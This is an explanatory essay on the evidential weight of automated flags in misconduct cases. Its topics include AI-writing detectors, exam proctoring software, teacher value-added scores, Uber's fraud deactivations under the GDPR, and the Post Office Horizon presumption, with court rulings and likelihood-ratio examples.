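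With a false-positive rate of 1%, Turnitin's stated limit, the same calculation gives about 94%, so roughly one flagged student in eighteen would be innocent. Most of the others will have used AI, but whether they broke a rule depends on what the assignment allowed.

A detector's average false-positive rate can also mislead a panel about one student. If the detector tends to classify a student's normal style as AI-generated, that student's own false-positive rate could be 30% even when the average is 0.2%. Submitting the essay again would not reveal the problem, because the same model would probably make the same mistake.

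An innocent student has little with which to contest a flag. Turnitin doesn't show its AI report to students, though an instructor can share it, and the report doesn't list reasons that the student could rebut. Drafts and version history can be excellent evidence, but a student who wrote in a program that kept no history may have nothing to show. Asking the student to explain the essay is often more useful, although nerves or a disability can make an honest student seem evasive.

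The lecturer's own impression adds only modest evidence. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI. When the officers thought an essay was probably AI, GPTZero agreed 68% of the time, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2. Even this ratio may count some evidence twice, since a stilted style could have influenced both the officers and GPTZero.

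A panel could learn more by running the same detector on work the student certainly wrote, such as typed exam answers or essays from before ChatGPT. Turnitin can score old essays that are resubmitted and have at least 300 words of prose. If it flags several of them, its 100% score on the disputed essay is very weak evidence, but if it clears ten, the student can no longer plausibly blame the flag on an unusual style. Marber mentions no such test of Newby's earlier writing in the decision.

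## Automated proctoring of exams

Proctoring software records students while they take an exam, usually at home, and flags behavior that may indicate cheating. Its use grew quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when universities could not hold exams in person. Unlike an AI-writing score, a proctoring flag normally comes with a video that a panel can check it against. The video may confirm that a student kept looking to the left, but it often won't show what the student was looking at.

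### From a webcam to a suspicion score

Proctorio, a widely used product, is an extension for the Chrome browser. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) lists what the extension can measure. The last column of the table gives examples of innocent causes.

| Source | What the software measures | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Head and eye movement, extra faces, an empty chair | Working on paper; a relative walking in |
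| Microphone | Sound levels | Street noise |
| Keyboard, mouse and browser | Keystrokes, copying and pasting, leaving the exam page, resizing the window | Rearranging an answer; a pop-up |
| Exam records | Start time, end time, duration | A slow connection |

The university decides how much weight each measure gets, and Proctorio turns the weighted measures into a suspicion level from 0 to 100. By default, a level up to 35 is low and 60 or more is high. Proctorio also counts "abnormalities", which are ways a student differs from the group average. Because the comparison is with the group, looking down becomes normal if half the class is looking at hidden phones, but a lone student with a tic still stands out.

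A person is supposed to review the results. According to the digital-rights group EFF, Proctorio maintains that its software does not decide who cheated. EFF accuses proctoring companies of shifting the blame to schools. The reviewer usually sees only part of the recording. HU, a Dutch university, tells students in its *F.A.Q* that reviewers look afterward at only the moments the software marked as abnormal.

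Even when software records a student's behavior perfectly, someone must still infer from that behavior whether the student cheated. Suppose that 80% of cheats repeatedly look away from the screen, and so do 40% of honest students. A system that detected every glance would still have a likelihood ratio of only 2, and better cameras would not improve it because honest students would still look away. If 10% of the class cheated, about 18% of the flagged students would be guilty.

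### Known cheats at the University of Twente

To measure how well a system catches cheating, researchers need to know who cheated. At the University of Twente in the Netherlands, Bergmans and colleagues had 30 paid volunteers, all computer science undergraduates, take a mock exam monitored by Proctorio. They told six to cheat using technical methods of their own choosing and five to act nervously. The other 19 behaved normally. Staff then reviewed the recordings without knowing who had which role.

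At the default settings, none of the six students who cheated reached the high band, and neither did any honest student. Reviewers caught only one of the six, and a reviewer wrongly suspected one honest student. Honest students received the two highest scores, 51 and 49. One student who cheated scored 13 despite having websites, WhatsApp and class notes open in a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside the real one.

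The published scores make it possible to try other cut-offs. Some students had to restart the exam, and the table uses their highest score.

| Test | Cheats flagged, of 6 | Honest students flagged, of 24 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings, high (60 or more) | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Default settings, medium or high (36 or more) | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Extra weight on sound, high (60 or more) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
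| Human reviewers | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The sound setting looks better than the default, but the researchers designed it knowing which students had cheated, so it would probably do worse with a new class. They also tried to tailor settings to each cheat, but for three of the six, no combination could put the student in the top fifth of scores, which Eindhoven University of Technology recommends always reviewing by hand.

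The software's score determined how closely the human reviewers looked, so their review was not an independent check. They watched a recording in full only if it scored above 30 and spot-checked those that scored 20 or less, so the student whose recording scored 13 got only a spot check. They found whole recordings too boring to concentrate on, and the cameras showed nothing below the chest. The cheater they did catch had been locked out of the exam several times while trying to switch screens.

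Six cheats is a tiny sample. A system that catches 39% of cheats would miss all six about 5% of the time, and one that flags 12% of honest students would clear all 24 about as often. These cheats were also unusually skilled and could plan together, but less skilled students may be no easier to catch, since an earlier informal trial at Twente found cheat sheets virtually undetectable.

A Proctorio spokesperson responded by pointing Motherboard to three other studies with larger and more varied samples. Size matters less than whether a study includes known cheats. Many larger studies compare exam scores with and without proctoring. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) describes one that covered 648 students, in which average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower with webcam proctoring than in earlier classes without it. This suggests that proctoring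 deters cheating, which may be a good reason to use it. Bergmans and colleagues compare proctoring to a placebo that works because students believe in it. But lower average scores don't help a panel decide whether a particular flagged student cheated.

Some newer research has the same gap. Akçapınar (2026), in *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics*, labeled 23 of 52 students (44%) as high-risk because they had copied text, right-clicked or left the exam window during an in-person, supervised programming exam. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (2025), which appears to describe the same exam, explains that these signals were chosen by studying browser extensions that students use to cheat. Akçapınar then predicted the labels from students' earlier activity on the course website with 73% accuracy, compared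 with 56% for labeling everyone low-risk. But the labels record suspicious behavior, not known cheating, so the 73% does not measure how well the system identifies cheats.

### Flags and skin tone

Proctoring software can also flag a student simply because it fails to find their face. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) examined the output of another product, Respondus Monitor, for 357 students in four science courses at the University of Louisville in fall 2020.

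| Average per exam | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of flags | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| Share of time flagged | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Share of time with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

Men and women had similar results overall, but women with darker skin were 5.6 times as likely as women with lighter skin to be flagged. Cheating doesn't seem to explain the differences. The researchers watched 298 videos and saw possible cheating in 12, none of which showed a Black student. Students with darker or medium skin were slightly more likely to have the light behind or beside them, which may explain part of the gap. The results come from one version of one product, and the company may have improved it since.

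The software also rates each student as a low, medium or high priority for review. It rated four of the 12 possible cheats (33%) medium or high, compared with 18% of all students. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 2, similar to that of the medium-or-high band at Twente. The ratio is rough because the researchers were judging from video and could not know who had really cheated.

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at VU Amsterdam, complained of a similar problem with Proctorio, though nobody had accused her of cheating. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti cheating software could be racist says human rights institute* (2022) reports that the software sometimes removed her from exams with messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark". The university considered an unstable internet connection a better explanation than her skin color.

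In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights issued an interim ruling in Pocornie's favor. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* explains that the Institute relied on research showing that facial recognition generally works worse on darker skin. The Institute treated this as enough to presume discrimination and gave the university ten weeks to prove that the software was not discriminatory, according to Dutch News' *Software algorithm may have discriminated student* (2022). Shifting the burden of proof was reasonable because a university, unlike the student, can compare one student's problems with everyone else's.

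The final ruling, in 2023, cleared the university's use of the software. Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* reports that VU had shown that Pocornie did not have more problems than other students. That finding concerns one student, so it does not contradict the averages at Louisville. The Institute did not fault VU for failing to test the software beforehand, because VU had relied on Proctorio's information under the pressure of the pandemic, an excuse that is much weaker now. According to Erasmus Magazine, the Institute did find that VU had discriminated on the basis of race by taking seven months to deal with the complaint.

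### The October 2020 California bar exam

The California bar exam, which people must pass to practice law in the state, went online for the first time in October 2020. The State Bar of California announced that 8,920 of the 9,301 candidates took it remotely. At a committee meeting that December, State Bar program manager Tammy Campbell said that 3,190 of the remote candidates had their videos flagged, according to ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review*. The later figures in the table come from ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*.

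| Stage | Candidates | Share of online candidates | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam online | 8,920 | 100% | – |
| Video flagged | 3,190 | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| Received a violation notice | 432 | 4.8% | 13.5% |
| Violation affirmed by January 8, 2021 | 47 | 0.5% | 10.9% |

Another six cases were still pending on January 8, when the State Bar announced the 47 findings. Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* puts the number of notices at 429, a trivial difference.

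Only about one flag in 68 led to a finding. The share of flags that were correct may differ somewhat, because reviewers affirmed a notice only if they found clear and convincing evidence, and some of the candidates they cleared may have broken the rules. But breaking an exam rule is not always cheating. Candidates received notices because their eyes had been out of the camera's view or their audio had failed. Reginald Dulaney received one for using an electronic device, after his laptop crashed and he phoned the State Bar and the software company for help. The figures also exclude cheats whom the software missed.

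The State Bar's director of admissions told Bloomberg Tax that so many flags were "not alarming" given the number of candidates. That is fair if flags serve only as leads for reviewers, but the process was already serious for the 432 candidates who received notices. They had ten days to respond, and possible penalties included a score of zero and a mark against their character in the licensing process. Anyone who contested a finding would have their score withheld and could not take the February exam while the dispute continued.

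Officials elsewhere pursued far fewer cases. New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 remote candidates, and at that rate California would have had about 23 cases. ExamSoft, which provided the exam software, said that it left each jurisdiction to decide what counted as a violation, so much of the difference may come from the rules and the people applying them. Erin Joyce, a lawyer for some of the California candidates, said that the State Bar sent notices without anyone looking at the videos, but the State Bar described an initial staff review. Bloomberg Law's *Calif. Bar Clears Thousands of Exam Takers Flagged for Cheating* reports that professional proctors had first cut down the list of flagged candidates.

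Many institutions did not review flags at all. In May 2021 ProctorU (2021), a large proctoring company, announced that it would stop selling services that relied on AI alone to flag possible violations. Its clients had been reviewing only about 11% of flagged sessions, Higher Ed Dive reports, and the software often flagged harmless acts such as rubbing one's eyes. Two people would now have to verify suspicious behavior before the company reported it to an instructor. ProctorU sells human proctoring, so it had a commercial interest in criticizing AI-only services, but it was also admitting a weakness in a product it had sold. Unreviewed flags can do harm when instructors act on them. At Louisville, Yoder-Himes and colleagues heard that instructors often used flags as their main way of identifying cheating and rarely reported these cases to the university's grievance committees.

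### Website logs at Dartmouth's medical school

In 2021, Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine accused 17 students of cheating on remote closed-book exams. Administrators relied on records from Canvas, the website that held the course materials, rather than on video. They concluded from these records that the students had opened the materials during the exams. EFF says the school reviewed a full year of log data.

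A log entry shows that a device requested a page, but not that a person read the page or was even using the device. For example, a phone left logged in to a website can keep requesting updates from inside a bag. Dartmouth dropped seven cases against medical students after some students argued that it had mistaken this kind of automatic activity for cheating, according to *Dartmouth dismisses online cheating allegations against med students* in Becker's Hospital Review.

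The school had already found against the other ten students and sanctioned them. In June the dean, Duane Compton, dismissed those cases too, citing "new information" from the company that provided the website. KION's *Dartmouth medical school drops cheating sanctions against students* reports that he apologized and that the students' transcripts would not mention the proceedings. FIRE, a civil liberties group, had warned the school in March that it did not have enough evidence to charge them.

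Dropping the charges did not prove that every student was innocent. But if an honest student's device was as likely to generate the log entries as a cheating student's, the entries had a likelihood ratio of 1 and were no evidence of cheating. The school could have investigated this before charging anyone by leaving devices logged in and unused and looking for similar entries. It could also have asked the website's provider about the entries earlier.

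### A testing body's duty to consider the candidate's answer

The leading New York case on what a testing body owes an accused candidate predates proctoring software, but it also began with a numerical flag. Brian Dalton took the SAT, a college admission test, in May 1991 and scored 410 points higher when he retook it that November. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) automatically reviewed any increase above 350 points. A handwriting examiner concluded that different people had filled in the two answer sheets, and ETS told Dalton that someone else might have taken the second test for him.

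Dalton replied with evidence that he had had mononucleosis in May and had since taken a preparatory course, where his practice results were consistent with the higher score. A proctor and two students said that he had been in the room in November. His family's handwriting examiner concluded that Dalton had completed both sheets. ETS hired a second examiner, who agreed with its first, and continued to question the score.

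In *Dalton v Educational Testing Serv* (1995), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled five to two that ETS had broken its contract with Dalton. The contract let ETS cancel a score if it had "reason to question" the score's validity, so ETS did not have to prove cheating. It also did not have to investigate the information Dalton sent, but it had to consider relevant information in good faith because it had invited him to submit it. Some members of ETS's review board had testified that evidence of his presence at the test was irrelevant and that only a successful retest would change their minds.

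Levine, dissenting in *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service*, argued that ETS had considered Dalton's material, since it had responded by hiring another examiner, and that proof that Dalton was present did not explain the handwriting. The majority was more persuasive about relevance, because ETS had accused Dalton of sending someone else, and a proctor who remembered seeing him was evidence against that. The board could still have found the handwriting more convincing after weighing both.

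Dalton won a proper reconsideration of his evidence, but not the release of his score. The court thought forcing a testing service to certify a score it doubted would undermine everyone's trust in its scores. The court did not decide whether Dalton had cheated, and neither did the court in *Newby*, where Adelphi had ignored two contrary detector results.

A candidate flagged for looking away from the screen could use the same reasoning to make a testing body consider a medical letter or an account of a noisy room, if the body's contract invites such a reply. Dalton had also turned down a free retest, which he could have passed by scoring close enough to his November result. A supervised retest after a proctoring flag would let an honest candidate defend a score without explaining every glance in the recording, although a candidate who is ill or anxious on the day might still fail.

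## Dismissal and deactivation on an automated flag

Brian Dalton could challenge ETS because his contract limited its power to cancel a score. Most private employees in the United States have no comparable promise about their jobs. They work "at will", so if monitoring software wrongly flags a warehouse worker for theft, the employer can usually fire that worker without checking. The employer doesn't have to prove the theft, so nobody has to examine the software's error rate.

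A flag's weight matters legally only where a law or contract restricts dismissal. Union agreements usually require "just cause", which the employer must prove to an arbitrator if the union contests the dismissal. Some individual contracts also require just cause. Montana generally requires private employers to have good cause once a probation period ends. Many public employees are legally entitled to keep their jobs, and the Constitution bars the government from dismissing them without fair procedures.

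The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors. It allows polygraphs in some investigations of theft and similar losses, but even then the employer needs additional supporting evidence before dismissing anyone over the result. Congress has set no similar rule for software that flags theft or idleness.

State laws on automated employment decisions mostly deal with discrimination and notice. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI in decisions such as discipline and discharge, and has banned uses that discriminate against protected groups. An employer could comply with both rules while using an inaccurate detector, if it was wrong equally often about every group.

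California's privacy regulations come closer to addressing unreliable flags. From January 2027, covered businesses must notify workers before letting software replace human judgment in a dismissal, and must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. A review counts as human judgment only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Employers whose managers review flags this way do not have to provide the notice, opt-out or appeal.

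### The British test of reasonable belief

British law requires a fair reason for dismissing an employee who has served long enough to qualify for protection. The leading case on suspected misconduct is *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), in which the company suspected a shop worker of dishonesty over staff purchases. Under the *Burchell* test, the employer must have genuinely believed the employee was guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief and carried out a reasonable investigation. A tribunal also asks whether dismissal was within the range of reasonable responses, but it doesn't decide for itself whether the employee was guilty.

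A manager who trusts a flag genuinely believes that the employee is guilty, even if the trust is naive. With only a flag, it is harder to show that the manager had reasonable grounds for that belief and investigated reasonably. If software reports that an employee was idle for three hours, a reasonable manager would at least ask what the employee was doing and check whether the software can record that kind of work. But a tribunal judges the employer on what it knew, or should have found out, at the time, so a dismissal can be fair even if the software later proves faulty, as the accounting system behind the Post Office prosecutions did.

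In a 2023 Canadian case, *Besse v. Reach CPA*, an employer could check its software against independent records. The accounting firm Reach CPA installed a time-tracking program on Karlee Besse's laptop and found about 50 hours on her timesheets that the program had not recorded as work. Besse said she had been working on paper, which the program couldn't track. This could have explained the gap, but British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected it because she had printed too few documents and would have had to enter any work done on paper into the firm's system afterward. It ordered her to repay wages. The printing records made the firm's case much stronger than the time log alone would have.

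### Houston's value-added scores

Houston's public school teachers had the constitutional protection that private employees lack. Starting in the 2011–12 school year, their district rated them partly with EVAAS, a statistical system that the software company SAS developed. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) explains how it worked. EVAAS compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the resulting score by its standard error, a measure of how much the score could vary by chance:

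Teacher Gain Index = value-added score ÷ standard error

Suppose two teachers' students gain 3.3 points less than average. If the standard error is 1.5 for the first teacher, the index is −2.2. If the second teacher has fewer students and a standard error of 3, the index is only −1.1, because the shortfall could more easily be chance.

The district sorted teachers into five bands. The last column of the table gives the share of exactly average teachers who would land in each band by chance, assuming errors follow a bell curve and the model is otherwise perfect.

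| Teacher Gain Index | Rating | Average teachers landing here by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above | 2.3% |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above | 13.6% |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference | 68.3% |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below | 13.6% |
| Under −2 | Well below | 2.3% |

Among 5,000 exactly average teachers, about 114 would fall into the bottom band in any one year. Data errors or a flawed model would add to that number. An expert for the teachers pointed out that scores of −2.01 and −1.99 lead to different ratings although there is no meaningful difference between them.

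Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In its monitoring, the district counted teachers as ineffective if they scored −2 or lower, and it evaluated principals partly on whether the district met the goal. Over three years, between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective left.

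The Houston Federation of Teachers and nine teachers sued the school district, which replied that it had not dismissed anyone solely because of a low score. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith found that the record indicated otherwise. Four teachers had received letters saying that the school board had accepted a recommendation to terminate them for lack of student progress "and/or" insufficient growth in value-added scores.

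### Why the teachers could not check their scores

SAS kept its algorithms and code secret from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the scores, and it conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had. Each teacher received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them. A teacher might use the list to find a student who had been linked to them by mistake, but could not use it to check whether SAS had calculated the score correctly.

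Even a teacher who found a mistake could not get a prompt correction. The district explained that changing one teacher's information would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might alter other teachers' results. Smith concluded that a teacher would need the data behind all the scores to verify any single score.

Public school teachers facing dismissal in Texas already had a right to a hearing, a representative and cross-examination of witnesses, but questioning a principal might not tell them whether their score was right. The Constitution also entitled them to learn the reason for dismissal in enough detail to let them show any error. Smith held that the evidence amply supported their claim that a secret score did not meet this requirement.

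He relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers dismissed for drug use. Laboratory tests had found traces of cocaine in their urine, but the samples no longer existed by the time the controllers wanted their own tests. Although the controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director, the appeals court overturned the dismissals because the laboratory results were the only meaningful evidence and the controllers had no way to check them.

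Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because a urine test detects a physical substance by a widely accepted method, while EVAAS was meant to measure an intangible quality, effectiveness, by a method that researchers still disputed. The district objected that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but wrote that the proper remedy was then "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". A public employer can therefore buy a secret product but may not be able to use it to dismiss people.

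The district also argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Smith didn't believe that an officer could freely disregard the number the district used to define ineffective teaching. Employers often defend automated flags this way, and Smith's answer is persuasive. An employer's targets and its treatment of managers are better evidence of how much a score counts than a rule that calls the score advisory.

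The ruling only allowed the due process claim to go to trial, and the parties settled before a trial took place. The national teachers' union AFT reported that the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added measures, set up a panel on teacher appraisal and pay $237,000 toward legal costs. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

### A checkable score can still be a poor one

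Smith considered separately whether SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method and whether a correct score measured good teaching. The teachers' successful claim concerned only the calculation. On the second question, they argued that the scores were volatile, biased against teachers of certain classes and out of line with other measures. Smith held that their claim failed even if all this was true, because the Constitution requires only a rational connection between a policy and a legitimate goal, and allows governments to use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' experts had also agreed that EVAAS scores correlated with effectiveness, if effectiveness meant raising test results.

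The protection is therefore limited, because a district could publish its formula and all its data, let every teacher verify the arithmetic, and still dismiss people on a weak measure.

One of the earlier rulings that Smith discussed, *Trout v. Knox County Board of Education* (2016), used faulty statistical reasoning to defend value-added scores. Teachers in Tennessee had challenged the use of the scores to award bonuses. The court reasoned that a civil trial needs only 51% confidence, so it must be rational to rely on scores with a 68% confidence level. But a 68% confidence level describes how often a range of one standard error either side of the score would contain the true value. It doesn't mean that a teacher with a low score has a 68% chance of being ineffective. That chance also depends on how many teachers are ineffective. The court made much the same error as treating a 1% false-positive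 rate as a 99% probability of guilt.

### Uber's fraud signals and its human reviewers

People who work through an app often have neither the teachers' constitutional protection nor an employee's protection against unfair dismissal. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers are "workers", a category with rights such as the minimum wage but no right to claim unfair dismissal. Drivers who lost their accounts sued under data protection law instead, in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters.

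Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

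The deactivation case involved four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Uber told each driver that it was closing their account for fraud, and nobody at the company spoke to them beforehand. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* recounts that only one of the messages described the behavior and that Uber treated all four decisions as final.

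Uber said that people had made these decisions. It said its software flagged possible fraud to a specialist team in Kraków, which investigated under internal protocols, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. The lower court accepted this explanation in 2021 and found "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that Uber had failed to show that the team's work was much more than a "purely symbolic act", according to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the ruling. The court found no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a warning and temporary block, then used those conversations to decide whether to close their accounts.

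The missing conversation mattered because two reviewers who look only at the software's evidence may repeat its mistake. Suppose software flags 100 drivers, 80 of whom committed fraud. The table uses invented rates to compare reviewers who approve nearly every flag with reviewers who hear from the drivers and clear most of the innocent ones.

| Review | Guilty drivers deactivated, of 80 | Innocent drivers deactivated, of 20 | Share of deactivated drivers who are guilty |
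|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 95% of correct flags and 90% of wrong ones | 76 | 18 | 81% |
| Approves 90% of correct flags and 30% of wrong ones | 72 | 6 | 92% |

Both companies could truthfully say a human had reviewed every case. The first review barely improves on the software's 80%. A court could learn a lot by asking how often reviewers overrule the software, though a low rate might also mean the software is very accurate. The best test would be to give reviewers some flags the company already knows are wrong.

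The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data behind the decisions, in a form that let them check whether it was accurate and lawfully used. It held that trade secrets did not justify a complete refusal. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not complied, and the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) reported penalties of €584,000. The rulings gave the drivers a right to see the evidence, an earlier and smaller step than regaining their accounts, and did not establish that they were innocent of fraud.

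### When a score is itself the decision

In the Uber case, the same company ran the software and made the decision. Often, though, one company produces a score and another acts on it, so each can say that the other is responsible. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in December 2023 in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had merely supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

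The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law. The lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score, so it can't explain it, and the agency would have no duty to explain because it hadn't decided anything. Houston's teachers were stuck in a similar gap between their district and SAS. (How much of an explanation a scoring company owes is the subject of a later ruling, on Dun & Bradstreet Austria.)

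*SCHUFA* was about credit, but its reasoning extends naturally to a fraud score that an employer buys from a vendor. A manager's signature on the dismissal letter would not necessarily take the score outside Article 22. It is harder to say how much reliance counts as strong. An employer that always dismisses people above a threshold clearly relies strongly on the score, but one that uses it to choose whom to investigate, and often clears those people, has a good argument that its reliance is not strong.

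Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifts the general restriction in Article 22 and lets companies make significant automated decisions, provided they tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so a token review does not avoid these duties. Software can therefore make a decision that a person reviews only afterward, but an employer that dismissed an employee protected from unfair dismissal this way would still have to satisfy *Burchell*.

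### Suspension before anyone looks

Someone who earns by the day can lose income if a person reviews the flag only after the account is suspended. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for suspending accounts automatically. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud and those with low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. The French regulator, CNIL, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these deactivations counted as automated decisions because no human took part, and that they significantly affected drivers because a blocked driver can't earn through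 the app.

Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final ruling. Uber said that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026) and that the company now provides human reviews and appeals.

The fine matters to how much weight a flag should carry because it covers temporary suspensions as well as final decisions. A company can reasonably argue that it must act at once when fraud is under way or a passenger may be in danger, and that a short suspension does less harm than a wrongful dismissal. That argument weakens each day that no one reviews the case. It is also much weaker for low ratings, which build up over many trips and leave plenty of time to contact the driver.

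It is hard to establish how often these suspensions are wrong. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The workers reported this themselves, and a company may clear someone because it can't prove its case. Others may have been innocent and never contested the decision. But if the share cleared is even roughly right, a deactivation is poor evidence of misconduct until someone has checked it.

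### A human decision for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than Article 22 for people who work through apps. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, whereas Article 22 has exceptions that can allow software to decide alone. The directive also requires platforms to give the people who oversee these systems the training and authority to overrule them, and to protect them from punishment for doing so. This protection addresses a weakness in many review schemes, since an employee who fears trouble for overruling the software will probably approve its flags.

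The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day a suspension or termination takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. These rights also cover decisions that software only supported, so a platform can't avoid them by arguing about how much its reviewers contributed. But the directive doesn't say how accurate a fraud flag must be or how much other evidence a reviewer needs. A careful reviewer with no information about false positives could still give a flag too much weight.

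The directive also presumes that people are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise, and this may matter just as much for dismissals. The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers is wrongly classified as self-employed. Employee status could bring these workers under national laws that require a good reason for dismissal, and the platform would then have to defend the accusation as well as its procedure.

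Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* that all but four missed it. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by December 1, and the fourth was apparently Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with them in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. The Czech Republic expected the main provisions of its law to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Szabová (2026) in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*.

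The delay matters because an individual generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it is part of national law. The Commission can take late governments to court, but that doesn't restore a suspended account. If an app suspends a courier in Berlin for suspected fraud in December 2026, the courier must still rely on the GDPR and existing German law, and may have to sue to find out what the software flagged.

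## Computer output presumed correct: the Post Office and Michigan cases

A courier who sues to find out what the software flagged can at least make the platform defend its decision, but the criminal courts of England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. This presumption helped the state-owned Post Office prosecute hundreds of the people who ran its branches. Michigan's unemployment agency built much the same assumption into its procedures and wrongly found tens of thousands of claims fraudulent.

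Neither system used machine learning. Horizon, the Post Office's system, was accounting software, and Michigan's MiDAS applied fixed rules that people had written. But the English presumption applies equally to this kind of software and to trained classifiers. Faults should also be easier to find in fixed rules, because a programmer can trace the rules step by step. Branch managers still couldn't show what was wrong with a ledger, and it will probably be even harder for a person to challenge an accusation based on a model that its own developer can't fully explain.

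### Shortfalls in the branch accounts

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices, often alongside a shop. From 1999 they recorded their sales, withdrawals and payments on Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied. At the end of each accounting period the manager counted the cash and stock:

shortfall = amount Horizon calculated − amount the manager counted

If the Post Office's Horizon system overstates the cash a branch should hold, the error looks exactly like missing money. In 2015 a manager in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording the arrival of £8,000 at a mobile branch when the screen failed to respond, so she pressed Enter several more times. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

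The Post Office held managers liable for shortfalls. A manager who couldn't explain a shortfall could pay it personally, or sign accounts showing cash that wasn't there and open the branch as usual the next day. Signing such accounts is false accounting. Many managers later pleaded guilty to it, so no court examined Horizon in their cases. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that used Horizon's figures. The Post Office, the alleged victim, prosecuted about 700 of these cases itself.

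### The repeal of section 69

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to keep a computer-produced document out of evidence unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. It considered the section burdensome and thought that most computer errors were either easy to spot or caused by wrong data entry. But a fault that changes a total by a plausible amount is hard to spot and isn't caused by data entry. Parliament had already dropped the equivalent rule for civil cases, and it repealed section 69 in 1999.

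That left a presumption from judge-made law that the software was working correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned. The party relying on the evidence must then prove that the software was working correctly.

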